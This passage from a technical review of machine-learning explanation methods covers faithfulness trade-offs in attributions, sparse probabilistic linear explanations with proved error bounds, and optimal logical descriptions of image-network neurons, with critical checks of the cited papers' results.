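Because $\tilde f$ is usually not available, they estimate the gap by the change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the explanation. This makes the trade-off true by definition, because an explanation that lowers the expected frequency by some amount has an estimated gap of that same amount. For an image network with the standard activation function $\max(0,x)$, the plain gradient has an expected frequency of 0.390 in their units. SmoothGrad has an expected frequency of 0.286 and a gap of 0.104, while Grad-CAM has 0.293 and 0.097. Both pairs add up to 0.390. The estimate can also miss real errors. A heat map flipped from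 left to right has the same expected frequency as the original, so its estimated gap is zero even though it highlights the wrong side of the image.

More usefully, they found that the severity of the trade-off depends on the model. When they trained the network with a smoother activation function, the expected frequency of its plain gradient fell to 0.202, with no gap because the explanation was still the gradient. On a pretrained vision transformer, SmoothGrad changed the frequency by only 0.001, compared with 0.017 on ResNet-50. Someone who can retrain the model may therefore get explanations that are both simple and faithful, while an auditor with a finished model still has to choose how much weight to give each property.

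### Evidence from users

The case for adjustable weights depends on the claim that different tasks call for different properties. Tadesse and colleagues cite several studies to support this claim. They rely on *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) for the contrast between faithfulness and robustness. Pan and Doshi-Velez co-wrote both papers.

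Nofshin and colleagues gave people three tasks: judging whether a decision relied on a forbidden feature, saying whether an output would go up or down after a change to one feature, and predicting the output itself. The explanations were attributions made as faithful as possible, either with no other constraint or subject to being sparse, robust, or both. The researchers first simulated users with small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples, then picked the settings in which the kind of explanation made a clear difference. This produced 17 predictions that people would do better with one kind of explanation than with another.

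They then recruited 287 people online, of whom 156 passed the comprehension checks. Participants diagnosed imaginary aliens, so that prior knowledge could not help them, and received the attributions as advice from an "alien researcher". Each studied ten examples with answers, then judged 30 cases. The groups were small, with a median of ten people.

Seven of the 17 predictions held among all participants, and no significant effect was in the opposite direction to a prediction. The clearest result was for the forbidden feature, where faithful explanations beat all three alternatives. The model often relied on this feature only slightly, and an explanation that rounded its score to zero hid this. Robust explanations beat only the sparse ones on the question of what would change the output. None of the five predicted differences was significant when people had to predict the output under time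 pressure.

Nofshin and colleagues also report that 13 of the 17 predictions held for the better half of each group. They selected this half by score on the same questions they were analysing, which left about five people per group. They did this because some participants seemed to have found a way to use the explanation while the rest were guessing. That may be right, but a new study would have to confirm it by measuring ability beforehand.

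The support for robustness is weaker than the headline result suggests for another reason. The model in that task had a steady trend with small waves on top, and the robust explanations captured the trend but left out the waves. As with the step from 1 to 2 on the cubic function, scores like these can predict larger changes better than a local gradient. But several participants with robust explanations did well without using them, by working out a rule from the ten examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that explanations that never changed were easier to ignore.

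Nofshin and colleagues also tested only extremes. Their robust explanations were as robust as possible, with faithfulness second, whereas POE's distinctive feature is the range in between. They also measured faithfulness by how well the scores reproduce the model's output rather than by the gradient. They built their explanations from functions they already knew or by sampling attributions at random, and found random sampling ineffective at producing explanations with different properties. POE removes that obstacle, so researchers could now give people explanations at several intermediate weights and find out which ones help.

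## Sparse linear explanations with proved error bounds

POE shortens its explanations by penalising the size of the scores, so a user who wants exactly five non-zero scores has to try different penalties until five remain. One can instead fix the number of features in advance and look for the best explanation of that length. Researchers have proved bounds on how misleading such explanations can be, and that the best one can be extremely hard to find. Both lines of work began with logic-based explanations, which contain no scores.

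### Sets of features that fix the prediction

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, developed the idea for yes-or-no classifiers, with college admissions as an example. Sufficient reasons can be used to look for discrimination. The reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier makes biased decisions in other cases.

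A sufficient reason with no superfluous feature is also called an abductive explanation. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) gives an example with three small decision trees that predict whether somebody earns less than $50,000. The model adds up one number from each tree and predicts the lower income if the total is negative. For one man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the total is −0.4073. If his education and hours stay fixed, changing the other features can raise the total to at most −0.0010, so the prediction stays the same. Those two features are therefore an abductive explanation. The only other one is education and marital status. His relationship to the household appears in neither explanation, but LIME and SHAP both gave it a non-zero score.

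To find an abductive explanation, one starts with all the features and considers them one at a time. A solver checks whether the prediction could change if that feature were free to vary. If it could not, the feature is removed. Every feature left at the end is needed, but a different order might have given a smaller set.

The guarantee of an abductive explanation covers every combination of values, including those that never occur in practice. Yu and colleagues point out that this makes abductive explanations longer than necessary. These explanations are also narrow because they usually fix exact values. For example, a rule about patients who are 180 cm tall and 56 years old applies to very few people.

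Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, replace the exact values with ranges. An earlier method widened each range in small steps and checked after every step that the prediction still held. Their first method, Onestep, instead solves an optimisation problem for each end of each range to find the furthest safe value directly. But widening one range as far as possible can leave the others almost no room to widen, so their second method, Twostep, limits the first expansions. The resulting wider explanations are still correct for every input they cover. On 12 datasets, with support vector machines and small neural networks as the models, Twostep's explanations covered up to 72.60% more cases than Onestep's and took 55.65% more computing time to produce.

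### Allowing exceptions, and adding weights

A rule becomes much shorter if it may have exceptions. In an example from *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche and colleagues imagine an approved loan applicant whose approval is certain only if six features stay fixed, including her income, citizenship and length of employment. Two of them, an income of at least 65,000 and debts of at most 30% of income, might be enough for 98% of the applicants who share them. The remaining 2% is the relevance error. For a perturbation distribution over inputs $z$ and a limit of $k$ features, the problem is to find the set $S$ that minimises

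$$P\big(f(z) \neq f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| \le k.$$

A popular method called Anchors also looks for short rules with few exceptions. It adds conditions by beam search until the rule is accurate enough, but doesn't guarantee that the rule is short.

A set of features does not show which way each feature pushed the output, or how far. Koriche and colleagues therefore give each feature a weight. They code every feature as $+1$ or $-1$ and look for a weight vector $w$ that has at most $k$ non-zero entries and satisfies $w \cdot x = f(x)$. This second condition, which they call anchoring, makes the explanation reproduce the prediction exactly. The relevance error becomes

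$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac14 (f(z) - f(x))^2 \mid w \cdot z = w \cdot x\big],$$

the average squared difference in output among inputs that the explanation cannot tell apart from $x$. For a classifier with outputs $-1$ and $+1$, the factor of 1/4 turns this into the probability of a different prediction.

In the main example, a customer gets a loan at 8% interest. Her debts are below 30% of her income, so that feature is $+1$. Her credit history is shorter than ten years, so the feature "at least ten years" is $-1$. The weights are −0.03 and −0.11, so her low debts contribute −3 percentage points and her short history +11, for a total of 8. A set containing the same two features would not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

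However, the relevance error does not determine these numbers. Unless the weights happen to cancel, $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$ holds only for inputs that match $x$ on every feature with a non-zero weight. Contributions of 4 and 4 points, or of 20 and −12, would therefore single out the same customers as −3 and +11 and have the same relevance error. Minimising the objective determines which features are used, but allows almost any weights on them that add up to the prediction.

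### Choosing and counting

The best explanation is hard to find for two reasons. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 75 million sets of five to choose from. For each set, about $4 \times 10^{28}$ inputs agree with $x$ on those five features, and we have to know what fraction of them get the same prediction as $x$.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* that deciding whether some set of at most $k$ features fixes the prediction with a given probability is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. This means the problem is in that class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. The NP part corresponds to the search among sets, and the PP part to deciding whether enough of an enormous number of cases have some property.

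Sampling largely solves the counting problem. A few thousand random inputs give a good estimate of the fraction, which is enough to tell whether it meets the threshold unless the true fraction is very close to it. The search remains hard even if mistakes near the threshold are allowed. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest size, for any $\alpha > 0$, where $d$ is the number of features. Listing all the features is always within a factor of $d$, so no fast method can guarantee a much better result for every possible network. The networks in such proofs encode difficult logic problems, and the search may be much easier for a trained network.

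This result does not automatically carry over to linear explanations, because weights can cancel. With $x = (+1, -1, +1)$ and $w = (1, 1, 0)$, the weighted sum is 0, but it is also 0 for $(-1, +1, +1)$, which differs from $x$ on both features used. A linear explanation can therefore describe groups of inputs that no set of features can. Koriche and colleagues prove that finding the best one is still NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Their proof has three steps:

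1. When all inputs are equally likely, the group described by $w$ splits into equal-sized subgroups, each with its own fixed values for the features used. The group's error is the average of the subgroups' errors, so at least one subgroup does as well as the whole group.
2. That subgroup may have values that differ from those of $x$, and so be no explanation of $x$ at all. To limit what it can exploit, the proof replaces certain features by $k+1$ new ones each. Only the parity of the new features matters, that is, whether an odd or even number of them is on. Fixing $k$ of them leaves at least one free, so the parity is still a coin toss.
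3. In networks built this way, a good enough subgroup exists only if there is also one that matches $x$. The linear problem then has the same answer as a standard problem already known to be NP^PP-complete.

The results differ when the explanation covers the whole model rather than a single input. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, by Bassan, Huang and Katz, covers sufficient reasons and also contrastive reasons, which are sets of features whose change can alter the prediction. Both kinds are hard to find for a single input because adding a feature can make the explanation worse. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have debts and no guarantor. Half of all applicants have debts and, independently, half have a guarantor, so 75% get a loan. For an approved applicant with debts and a guarantor, fixing only her debts lowers the probability of approval to 50%, and fixing the guarantor as well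 raises it to 100%. With a threshold of 70%, the empty set passes but the set containing only her debts fails. Discarding features one at a time is unreliable because a set that fails may contain a smaller one that passes. For decision trees, finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous features takes polynomial time if the guarantee is strict, but is NP-hard if it is probabilistic.

Averaging over all applicants removes this obstacle. The measure is now the probability that a randomly drawn applicant and another drawn from those who match her on the features in $S$ get the same decision. In the example, this probability is 62.5% if $S$ is empty, 75% if it contains either feature, and 100% if it contains both. Adding features to $S$ splits the matching groups into smaller ones, which can never lower the average. If a fraction $p$ of a group is approved, two of its members get the same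 decision with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and because this function is convex, the average after a split is at least as high as before.

One can therefore safely discard features one at a time. For a fixed dataset, this gives a minimal explanation of any model, even a neural network, in polynomial time. *Unifying Formal Explanations* also gives algorithms that come within a constant factor of the smallest global explanation, and proves that no bounded approximation is possible for the corresponding single-input problem. A global explanation of the lender's rule might satisfy a regulator, but it would not tell a particular applicant why she was refused.

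### From relevance to fidelity

Koriche and colleagues keep the question about one input and change the objective. The fidelity error of $w$ is

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac14 (w \cdot z - f(z))^2\big],$$

the surrogate's squared error over the whole neighbourhood of $x$. It involves no matching, so every sampled input counts, and minimising it is a regression problem much like LIME's. The perturbation distribution is simple too. Each feature independently keeps its value with probability $1/(1+e^{-\sigma})$, and the user chooses $\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ means a smaller neighbourhood.

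For any anchored explanation with at most $k$ non-zero weights, they prove that

$$R(w) \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k\, F(w).$$

The proof uses the anchoring, which makes the surrogate return $f(x)$ on every input $z$ with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$. The relevance error $R(w)$ is therefore the surrogate's average error on those inputs. If they make up a fraction $q$ of the neighbourhood, they alone contribute $q R(w)$ to the fidelity error $F(w)$, so $R(w) \le F(w)/q$. They include every input that keeps all $k$ features, so $q$ is at least $(1+e^{-\sigma})^{-k}$.

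The relevance error can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty once the right-hand side reaches 1. With five features, this happens at the following fidelity errors:

| $\sigma$ | Probability that a feature keeps its value | Factor for $k=5$ | Fidelity error at which the bound is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.3 | 0.78 |

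A large $\sigma$ makes the bound tighter partly by making the explanation's task easier. With 12 features and $\sigma = 3$, about 56% of the sampled inputs are identical to $x$, and a surrogate that always outputs the model's prediction for $x$ has no error on those inputs.

The bound also works in only one direction, since a small fidelity error guarantees a small relevance error but not the reverse. In the loan example, suppose rates depend only on debts and credit history, with all four combinations equally likely. Customers with low debts pay 8% if their history is short and 5% if it is long. Customers with high debts pay 12% and 9% respectively. For a customer with low debts and a short history, an explanation that uses both features has a relevance error of zero, since everyone who matches on both pays 8%. But a weighted sum of two features coded as $\pm1$ changes sign when both features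 flip, so if it predicts 8% for this customer, it predicts −8% for one with high debts and a long history. Even with the best weights under this constraint, its mean squared error is about 108 squared percentage points.

Koriche and colleagues allow a constant term, which counts as one of the $k$ weights. With $k=2$, a constant of 9.25 and a contribution of −1.25 from low debts also add up to 8, and the mean squared error is only about 3.4. Minimising fidelity error would select this explanation and drop credit history, although it groups customers who pay 5% with those who pay 8%. With $k=3$, a constant and contributions of −2 for low debts and +1.5 for the short history fit all four rates exactly. Unlike −3 and +11, these contributions describe how the rates vary.

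### An exact solver and a fast one

The anchored regression problem is still NP-hard, because one has to choose the features. One of the two solvers of Koriche and colleagues is mixed integer programming, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. Given $m$ sampled inputs $z_i$, it minimises

$$\frac1m \sum_{i=1}^m \tfrac14\big(w \cdot z_i - f(z_i)\big)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x = f(x),\quad -u_j \le w_j \le u_j,\quad \sum_j u_j \le k,\quad u_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

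The variable $u_j$ switches feature $j$ on or off, and the feature's weight must be zero when the feature is off. If the solver finishes, it returns a certificate of optimality for this sample. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially.

The other solver, iterative hard thresholding, runs in polynomial time. It starts with a constant equal to $f(x)$ and no features. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest, then replaces them with the closest vector that is anchored and has at most $k$ non-zero entries. Finding this vector exactly takes about $d \log d + k^2$ operations. The step size follows from the theory and needs no tuning.

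The choice of $\sigma$ affects the two solvers differently. In a small neighbourhood, the features rarely change, so thresholding needs more samples to estimate the effect of changing them. Integer programming needs no more samples, because its guarantee depends only on the size of the weights, which the constraints limit.

| | Integer programming | Iterative hard thresholding |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case running time | exponential | polynomial |
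| Guaranteed error relative to the best on the sample, for $k=5$ | equal, if the solver finishes | within a factor of about 516 at $\sigma=1$ and 2,242 at $\sigma=3$ |
| Samples needed as $\sigma$ grows | unchanged | grow roughly as $e^{2\sigma}$ |

The factors in the last column come from the formula $1 + 81k\cosh^2(\sigma/2)$, to which the proof adds a small tolerance. At $\sigma=1$, getting from fidelity to relevance requires multiplying by a further 4.8. The result is below 1 only if the best achievable fidelity error is less than about 0.0004.

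The required sample sizes are just as pessimistic. For integer programming with $k=5$, 100 features, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires about 2.9 million samples. With the 5,000 samples used in most of the experiments, the same formula gives a tolerance of about 2.4, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. For thresholding on a dataset about adults' incomes, the required number is about $10^{11}$ at a tolerance of 0.01, although the results stopped improving at about 5,000 samples. These theorems show that the error shrinks with more data and that the number of features matters only logarithmically, but they do not certify any explanation in the experiments.

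### Sixteen datasets

Koriche and colleagues trained small neural networks on eight classification and eight regression datasets and explained ten predictions per dataset, for a total of 160 tasks. They set $k=5$ and $\sigma=1$ and drew 5,000 samples for each task. They compared their method with LIME and with MAPLE, which fits a linear surrogate using sample weights from a random forest.

Neither LIME nor MAPLE met both constraints. LIME always used five weights but never reproduced the prediction. Its average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset with 149 yes-or-no features. MAPLE failed to reproduce the prediction on 84% of the tasks and does not limit the number of non-zero weights, which averaged 598 on the largest dataset.

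LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than the integer program, for example 0.094 against 0.104 on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal offenders. This was possible because LIME did not have to reproduce the prediction being explained. Its relative advantage tended to be larger the further its output was from that prediction (correlation 0.92). Even without this constraint, LIME had the higher error on 56 of the 160 tasks.

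With a limit of two minutes per task, the solver proved optimality on all 100 tasks with at most 69 features, but on only two of the 60 tasks with 149 or more. It never proved optimality on Musk, a dataset of molecules with 644 yes-or-no features, where its best explanations had an average fidelity error of 0.124. To see how much this could be improved, Koriche and colleagues replaced the limit of five non-zero weights with a weaker condition, that the absolute weights add up to at most 5. This easier problem can be solved exactly, and its optimum of 0.077 is a lower bound for the original one. The true optimum is therefore between 0.077 and 0.124. This leaves room for an improvement of up to 38%, although they conclude that neither of their solvers falls significantly short of the best achievable fidelity.

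Better software might close the gap. Koriche and colleagues used a general-purpose solver with its default settings. Vidal and Ferry report that specialised solvers using graphics processors now handle up to 100,000 features in closely related regression problems, which add a penalty on the squared weights.

The average errors of thresholding and the exact integer-program solver agreed to three decimal places on 12 datasets and differed by at most 6% on the others. Thresholding took between 0.055 and 0.141 seconds per task at every size, though it ran on a graphics processor and the solver did not. Its guaranteed factor of 516 is a very poor guide to how it performs on networks like these.

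### How relevant the explanations were

The proved bound was too loose to add much evidence about relevance. Multiplying the integer program's fidelity errors on new samples by 4.79 gives average bounds between 0.51 and 1.09 on the eight classification datasets, so the average bound does not guarantee on any dataset that even half of the matching inputs keep the prediction. Koriche and colleagues measured far lower relevance errors, from 0.007 to 0.225. The highest was on Nomao, where the bound was above 1.

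A user can make the same measurement on a finished explanation by keeping its features fixed, varying the rest and counting how often the prediction changes. By a standard inequality, about 740 such inputs are enough to estimate the relevance error of a classifier's explanation to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. The bound is more useful as a reason to minimise fidelity error when searching for an explanation, since the relevance error jumps whenever a weight becomes zero and has no slope for a solver to follow.

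An explanation proved optimal for fidelity may not have the lowest relevance error. On COMPAS, the solver proved all its answers optimal, but their average relevance error was 0.070, compared with 0.057 for thresholding.

LIME had a higher relevance error than the integer program on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other. The median ratio of LIME's error to the integer program's was 1.3, and on a dataset of credit applications the errors were 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for the integer program. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, more data did not help LIME, and their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000.

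They attribute this to the missing anchor, but that cannot be the direct cause. Multiplying all of LIME's weights by the same number leaves the set of inputs with $w \cdot z = w \cdot x$ unchanged, so nearly any LIME explanation could be rescaled to reproduce the prediction without changing its relevance error. The difference must come from which features LIME selects. It probably selects more features that count strongly against the prediction, like the debts of the approved applicant with a guarantor. Holding such a feature fixed makes the prediction less likely. Anchoring discourages selecting these features, because the contributions then have to add up to the full value of the prediction. But somebody who got a loan in spite of her debts may well want to know about them, and for her a low relevance error would be the wrong objective.

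### What the proof says about the original model

All these results apply to functions of yes-or-no features. Koriche and colleagues divided each numerical attribute with more than four values into four ranges and gave the networks in their experiments one feature per range, such as "income is in the second quarter". A bank's model that takes income in euros would first need a rule for turning "second quarter" back into an amount, and the proof would apply to the model and that rule together. Each range counts separately towards the limit of five, so an explanation may use two of its five weights on income.

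The sampling causes a more serious problem. Exactly one of the four features for income should be on, but the perturbation distribution changes each of them independently. At $\sigma = 1$, a group of four has only about a 40% chance of still having exactly one feature on. The Californian house price dataset has eight such attributes, so only about one sample in 1,500 describes a possible house. The others might have two different ages, or no age at all. Only three or four out of 5,000 samples would be possible, so both the fidelity and the relevance errors mostly measure the network's behaviour on impossible inputs.

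Koriche and colleagues suggest extending the method to whole attributes, so that a single change moves income from one range to another. The bound would still hold, with a factor of $p^{-k}$ for $k$ attributes if each attribute keeps its value with probability $p$. Each sampled house would then have only one age, but independent changes could still produce combinations of attributes that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit history.

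Abductive explanations also cover impossible combinations, but this does not weaken their conclusion, because a guarantee for all inputs includes the real ones. An average over mostly impossible inputs, by contrast, may give almost no information about the real ones. Rocha Filho and colleagues also work with the numerical features directly, so their ranges describe the model itself. However, the solver needs a complete logical description of the model, while sampling needs only its outputs.

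One could also keep the sampling but draw real customers. The step $R(w) \le F(w)/q$ holds for any distribution, where $q$ is the fraction of inputs that match $x$ on the features the explanation uses. Only the formula for $q$ requires independent features, and one can estimate $q$ from data instead. If 1% of the other customers shared a customer's five values, the factor $1/q$ would be about 100, and the bound would be uninformative unless the fidelity error were below 0.01.

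## Finding the best logical description of a neuron

The explanations of Koriche and colleagues describe how a model's output depends on its input, but logical formulas can also describe a single neuron inside a neural network. In an image classifier, a neuron in a convolutional layer has one activation for each region of the image, and someone inspecting the network may want to know what makes the activation high. The candidate explanations are formulas such as "water AND NOT blue", built from concepts that people have marked in a collection of images. The objective compares the pixels where the formula holds with the pixels where the neuron is active.

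### Overlap as the objective

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced these formulas. They enlarge the neuron's activation map to the size of the image and count a pixel as active if its activation is among the neuron's highest 0.5% over the whole dataset. Let $N$ be the set of active pixels in all the images, and $M_L$ the set of pixels where the formula $L$ holds. The score to maximise is the intersection over union,

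$$\mathrm{IoU}(L) = \frac{|N \cap M_L|}{|N \cup M_L|}.$$

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no pixel in common. A formula's score falls both when it misses active pixels and when it covers inactive ones.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, use an example with six pixels and three unnamed concepts. If we call the concepts blue, boat and water, the scores are:

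| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| boat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| boat AND blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The last formula covers all three active pixels and one inactive one. No higher-scoring formula can be built by adding concepts one at a time and using each at most once.

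### Searching with a beam

An earlier method, Network Dissection, labelled each neuron with the single concept that fit it best, which can be found by trying every concept. But 1,198 concepts and the operators OR, AND and AND NOT give about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, keeping only the ten best formulas of each length and extending those by one more concept.

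Beam search can miss the best formula even on six pixels. If it keeps only one formula at a time, it starts with "boat", moves to "boat AND blue" and stops there, because every way of adding "water" lowers the score. The best formula contains "water AND NOT blue", which covers only pixel 3, the one pixel that "boat" misses. A narrow beam drops this part because it scores only 1/3 on its own.

Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. The mean score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", with a score of 0.05, whereas the ten-concept formula listed pitches, courts and baseball fields and scored 0.17. Some increase is automatic, because raising the length limit only adds candidate formulas. But the formulas also revealed neurons that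 respond to several unrelated things, and Mu and Andreas judged that 31% of the 128 neurons they inspected did so.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, made beam search much faster. They computed an optimistic estimate of each formula's score from the sizes and positions of the labelled regions, and skipped formulas whose estimate was too low. This cut the number of formulas that needed an exact score from about 40,000 per neuron to 129. The search is guaranteed to find the best formula the beam can reach, but not the best overall.

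### Ruling out formulas without scoring them

La Rosa and Gilpin obtain the overall optimum by separating pixels with exactly one label from pixels with several. For a formula $L$, let $I^U$ and $I^C$ be the numbers of active single-label and multi-label pixels it covers, and $E^U$ and $E^C$ the corresponding numbers of inactive pixels. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}(L) = \frac{I^U + I^C}{|N| + E^U + E^C}.$$

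Splitting the pixels into single-label and multi-label ones makes it possible to work out an operator's effect on the single-label pixels from the counts alone. When a concept is added to a formula, OR keeps the single-label pixels of both, AND removes them all, and AND NOT keeps only those of the formula. For multi-label pixels, the counts give only a range, because the overlap between the two sets is unknown.

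Sometimes the range is a single number. In the example, pixels 3 and 4 have one label each and the others have several. Only two of the multi-label pixels are active, and "boat" and "blue" each cover two active multi-label pixels, so they must cover the same ones. "Boat" covers no inactive multi-label pixel. We can therefore work out from the counts that "boat AND blue" scores 2/3, without comparing the pixels themselves.

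The algorithm also has to bound the score of every longer formula that begins with a given one. If up to $t$ more concepts may follow, all joined by OR, the number of active pixels covered in an image is at most

$$\min\big(I^C + \mathrm{Top}_t(I^C),\, N^C\big) + \min\big(I^U + \mathrm{Top}_t(I^U),\, N^U\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Top}_t$ is the sum of the $t$ largest concept counts in that image, $N^C$ is the number of active pixels with several labels, and $N^U$ is the number with one. OR never removes a pixel, so the inactive pixels already covered remain in the denominator. AND and AND NOT have similar bounds.

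Because a score of 2/3 is already secured in the example, we can discard two groups of formulas. Those that start with "water" and use only OR keep the inactive pixels 5 and 6, so they score at most 3/5. Those that start with "boat" and use only AND NOT cannot remove pixel 4, which has no other label, so they score at most 2/4. The bounds do not rule out a score of 1 for formulas that start with "water" and mix the operators, so the algorithm has to explore this group, which contains the optimum.

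The full search works as follows:

1. Count the four kinds of pixel for every concept.
2. For each concept and each selection of operators that may follow it, compute the highest score still possible and the lowest score guaranteed.
3. Take the group with the highest possible score and recompute its bounds image by image, which is slower but more precise than using totals. If it still leads, extend its formula with every concept and operator. If the formula is already complete, compute its exact score.
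4. Discard every group whose highest possible score is below the best guarantee so far, and return to step 3 until no group is left.

The result is therefore provably optimal, like a certified solution of an integer program. However, one bound in the main text needs correcting. It limits the number of inactive single-label pixels after AND NOT by the number of inactive multi-label pixels, which is unrelated. The guaranteed score can then be too high and eliminate the optimum. The appendix derives a version that avoids this, and the proof holds if the software uses it.

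"Optimal" also means best within a restricted set of formulas. Each concept can appear only once, and the formula grows by one concept at a time. This excludes "water AND NOT (blue AND boat)", for instance, even though it has only three concepts.

### How far beam search fell short

La Rosa and Gilpin ran their algorithm on 50 random neurons of ResNet-18 with three sets of labels. They allowed three concepts per formula and used a beam width of five.

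| Labels | Exact search, per neuron | Plain beam search | Beam search with the new estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes: 25 concepts, no overlap | 0.08 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| ADE20K: 847 concepts, no overlap | 91 seconds | 450 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Broden: 1,198 concepts, frequent overlap | 96 minutes | 99 minutes | 2 minutes |

On Broden, the exact search computed exact scores for only 47 formulas per neuron, but it computed estimates for more than 100 million. Scoring all 15 billion at 0.005 seconds each would take about two and a half years per neuron. La Rosa and Gilpin give 400 million hours, but they seem to have multiplied the 0.005 seconds by a count of elementary operations instead of formulas. For a layer of 512 neurons, the exact search would still take one graphics card about 34 days.

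They report that between 10% and 40% of the beam-search explanations on Broden were suboptimal. This count includes cases in which the two methods returned different formulas with the same score, and those beam-search results are optimal too. Without the ties, the shares are lower:

| Network | Formulas differ | Beam search scores lower | Mean IoU where formulas differ: beam search, optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
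| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073, 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046, 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039, 0.041 |

The ties still matter to a reader. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so there is no evidence for this. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which is better because it doesn't imply this. Both formulas cover the same pixels, so the objective scores them equally.

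When the scores differ, the gain is usually small. One of the larger improvements in ResNet-18 was from 0.045 for "(table AND dining room) OR lamp" to 0.051 for "(table OR chair) AND dining room", which is also a more coherent description. For another neuron, the optimum was "(pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop" (0.0691), while beam search found "butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat" (0.0687). Most people would probably find the beam search description more believable, and a difference of 0.0004 might well reverse on other images.

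La Rosa and Gilpin regard neurons with a score below 0.04 as uninterpretable and say that optimality is not of interest for such neurons. Beam search failed most often on DenseNet, but seven of the nine DenseNet examples they print have an optimum below 0.04, so finding the optimum often matters little there.

### The threshold and the labels

La Rosa and Gilpin stress that optimality is a property of the search problem, not of interpretability. Even the best formula usually leaves most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained. In the 2023 experiments on ResNet-18, the beam-search formulas had a mean score of 0.08. On average, they covered 15% of the active pixels, and the neuron was active on 18% of the pixels they covered. An improvement of a few per cent does little to change this.

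The result also depends on which activations count as active. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each. The lowest range had the highest mean score, 0.27, against 0.09 for the highest range. But its formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of formula. Large regions also overlap more by chance. Two unrelated regions have an expected score of about 0.25 if each covers 40% of the pixels, but only about 0.0025 if each covers 0.5%. Scores from different thresholds are therefore not comparable, and a low score at a high threshold can be much better evidence than a high score at a low one.

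With a high threshold, such as the top 0.5% of activations, the best-fitting formula may accurately describe behaviour that hardly affects the output. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. They propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts instead.

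The search is also limited to the concepts labelled in the dataset. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that detects vertical rails, but their dataset had no such label, and the search returned "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". An exact search could only have found a closer combination of the same labels. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses an external model to supply further labels, but the explanation then depends on that model's accuracy. Compositional explanations also need labels for individual pixels, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that they apply mainly to convolutional neurons.

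Intersection over union is only one possible score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compares 18 scores and tests whether each is sensitive to missing or superfluous labels. Intersection over union passes, but recall, the share of active pixels covered, does not. Correlation, cosine similarity and a measure based on precision and recall did best overall on neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in the final layer. The optimal description under a slightly worse score may be less accurate than a nearly optimal one under a better score.

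### Overlap and cause

A neuron that is active on boats may respond to the boats or to the water around them. La Rosa and colleagues tested this by hiding everything outside the formula's region and comparing the neuron's activations with the originals. The mean similarity was 0.62 for single concepts and 0.57 for three-concept formulas, although the three-concept formulas had higher overlap. The difference is small compared with the variation between neurons, but it gives no evidence that a formula with more overlap better identifies what drives the neuron.

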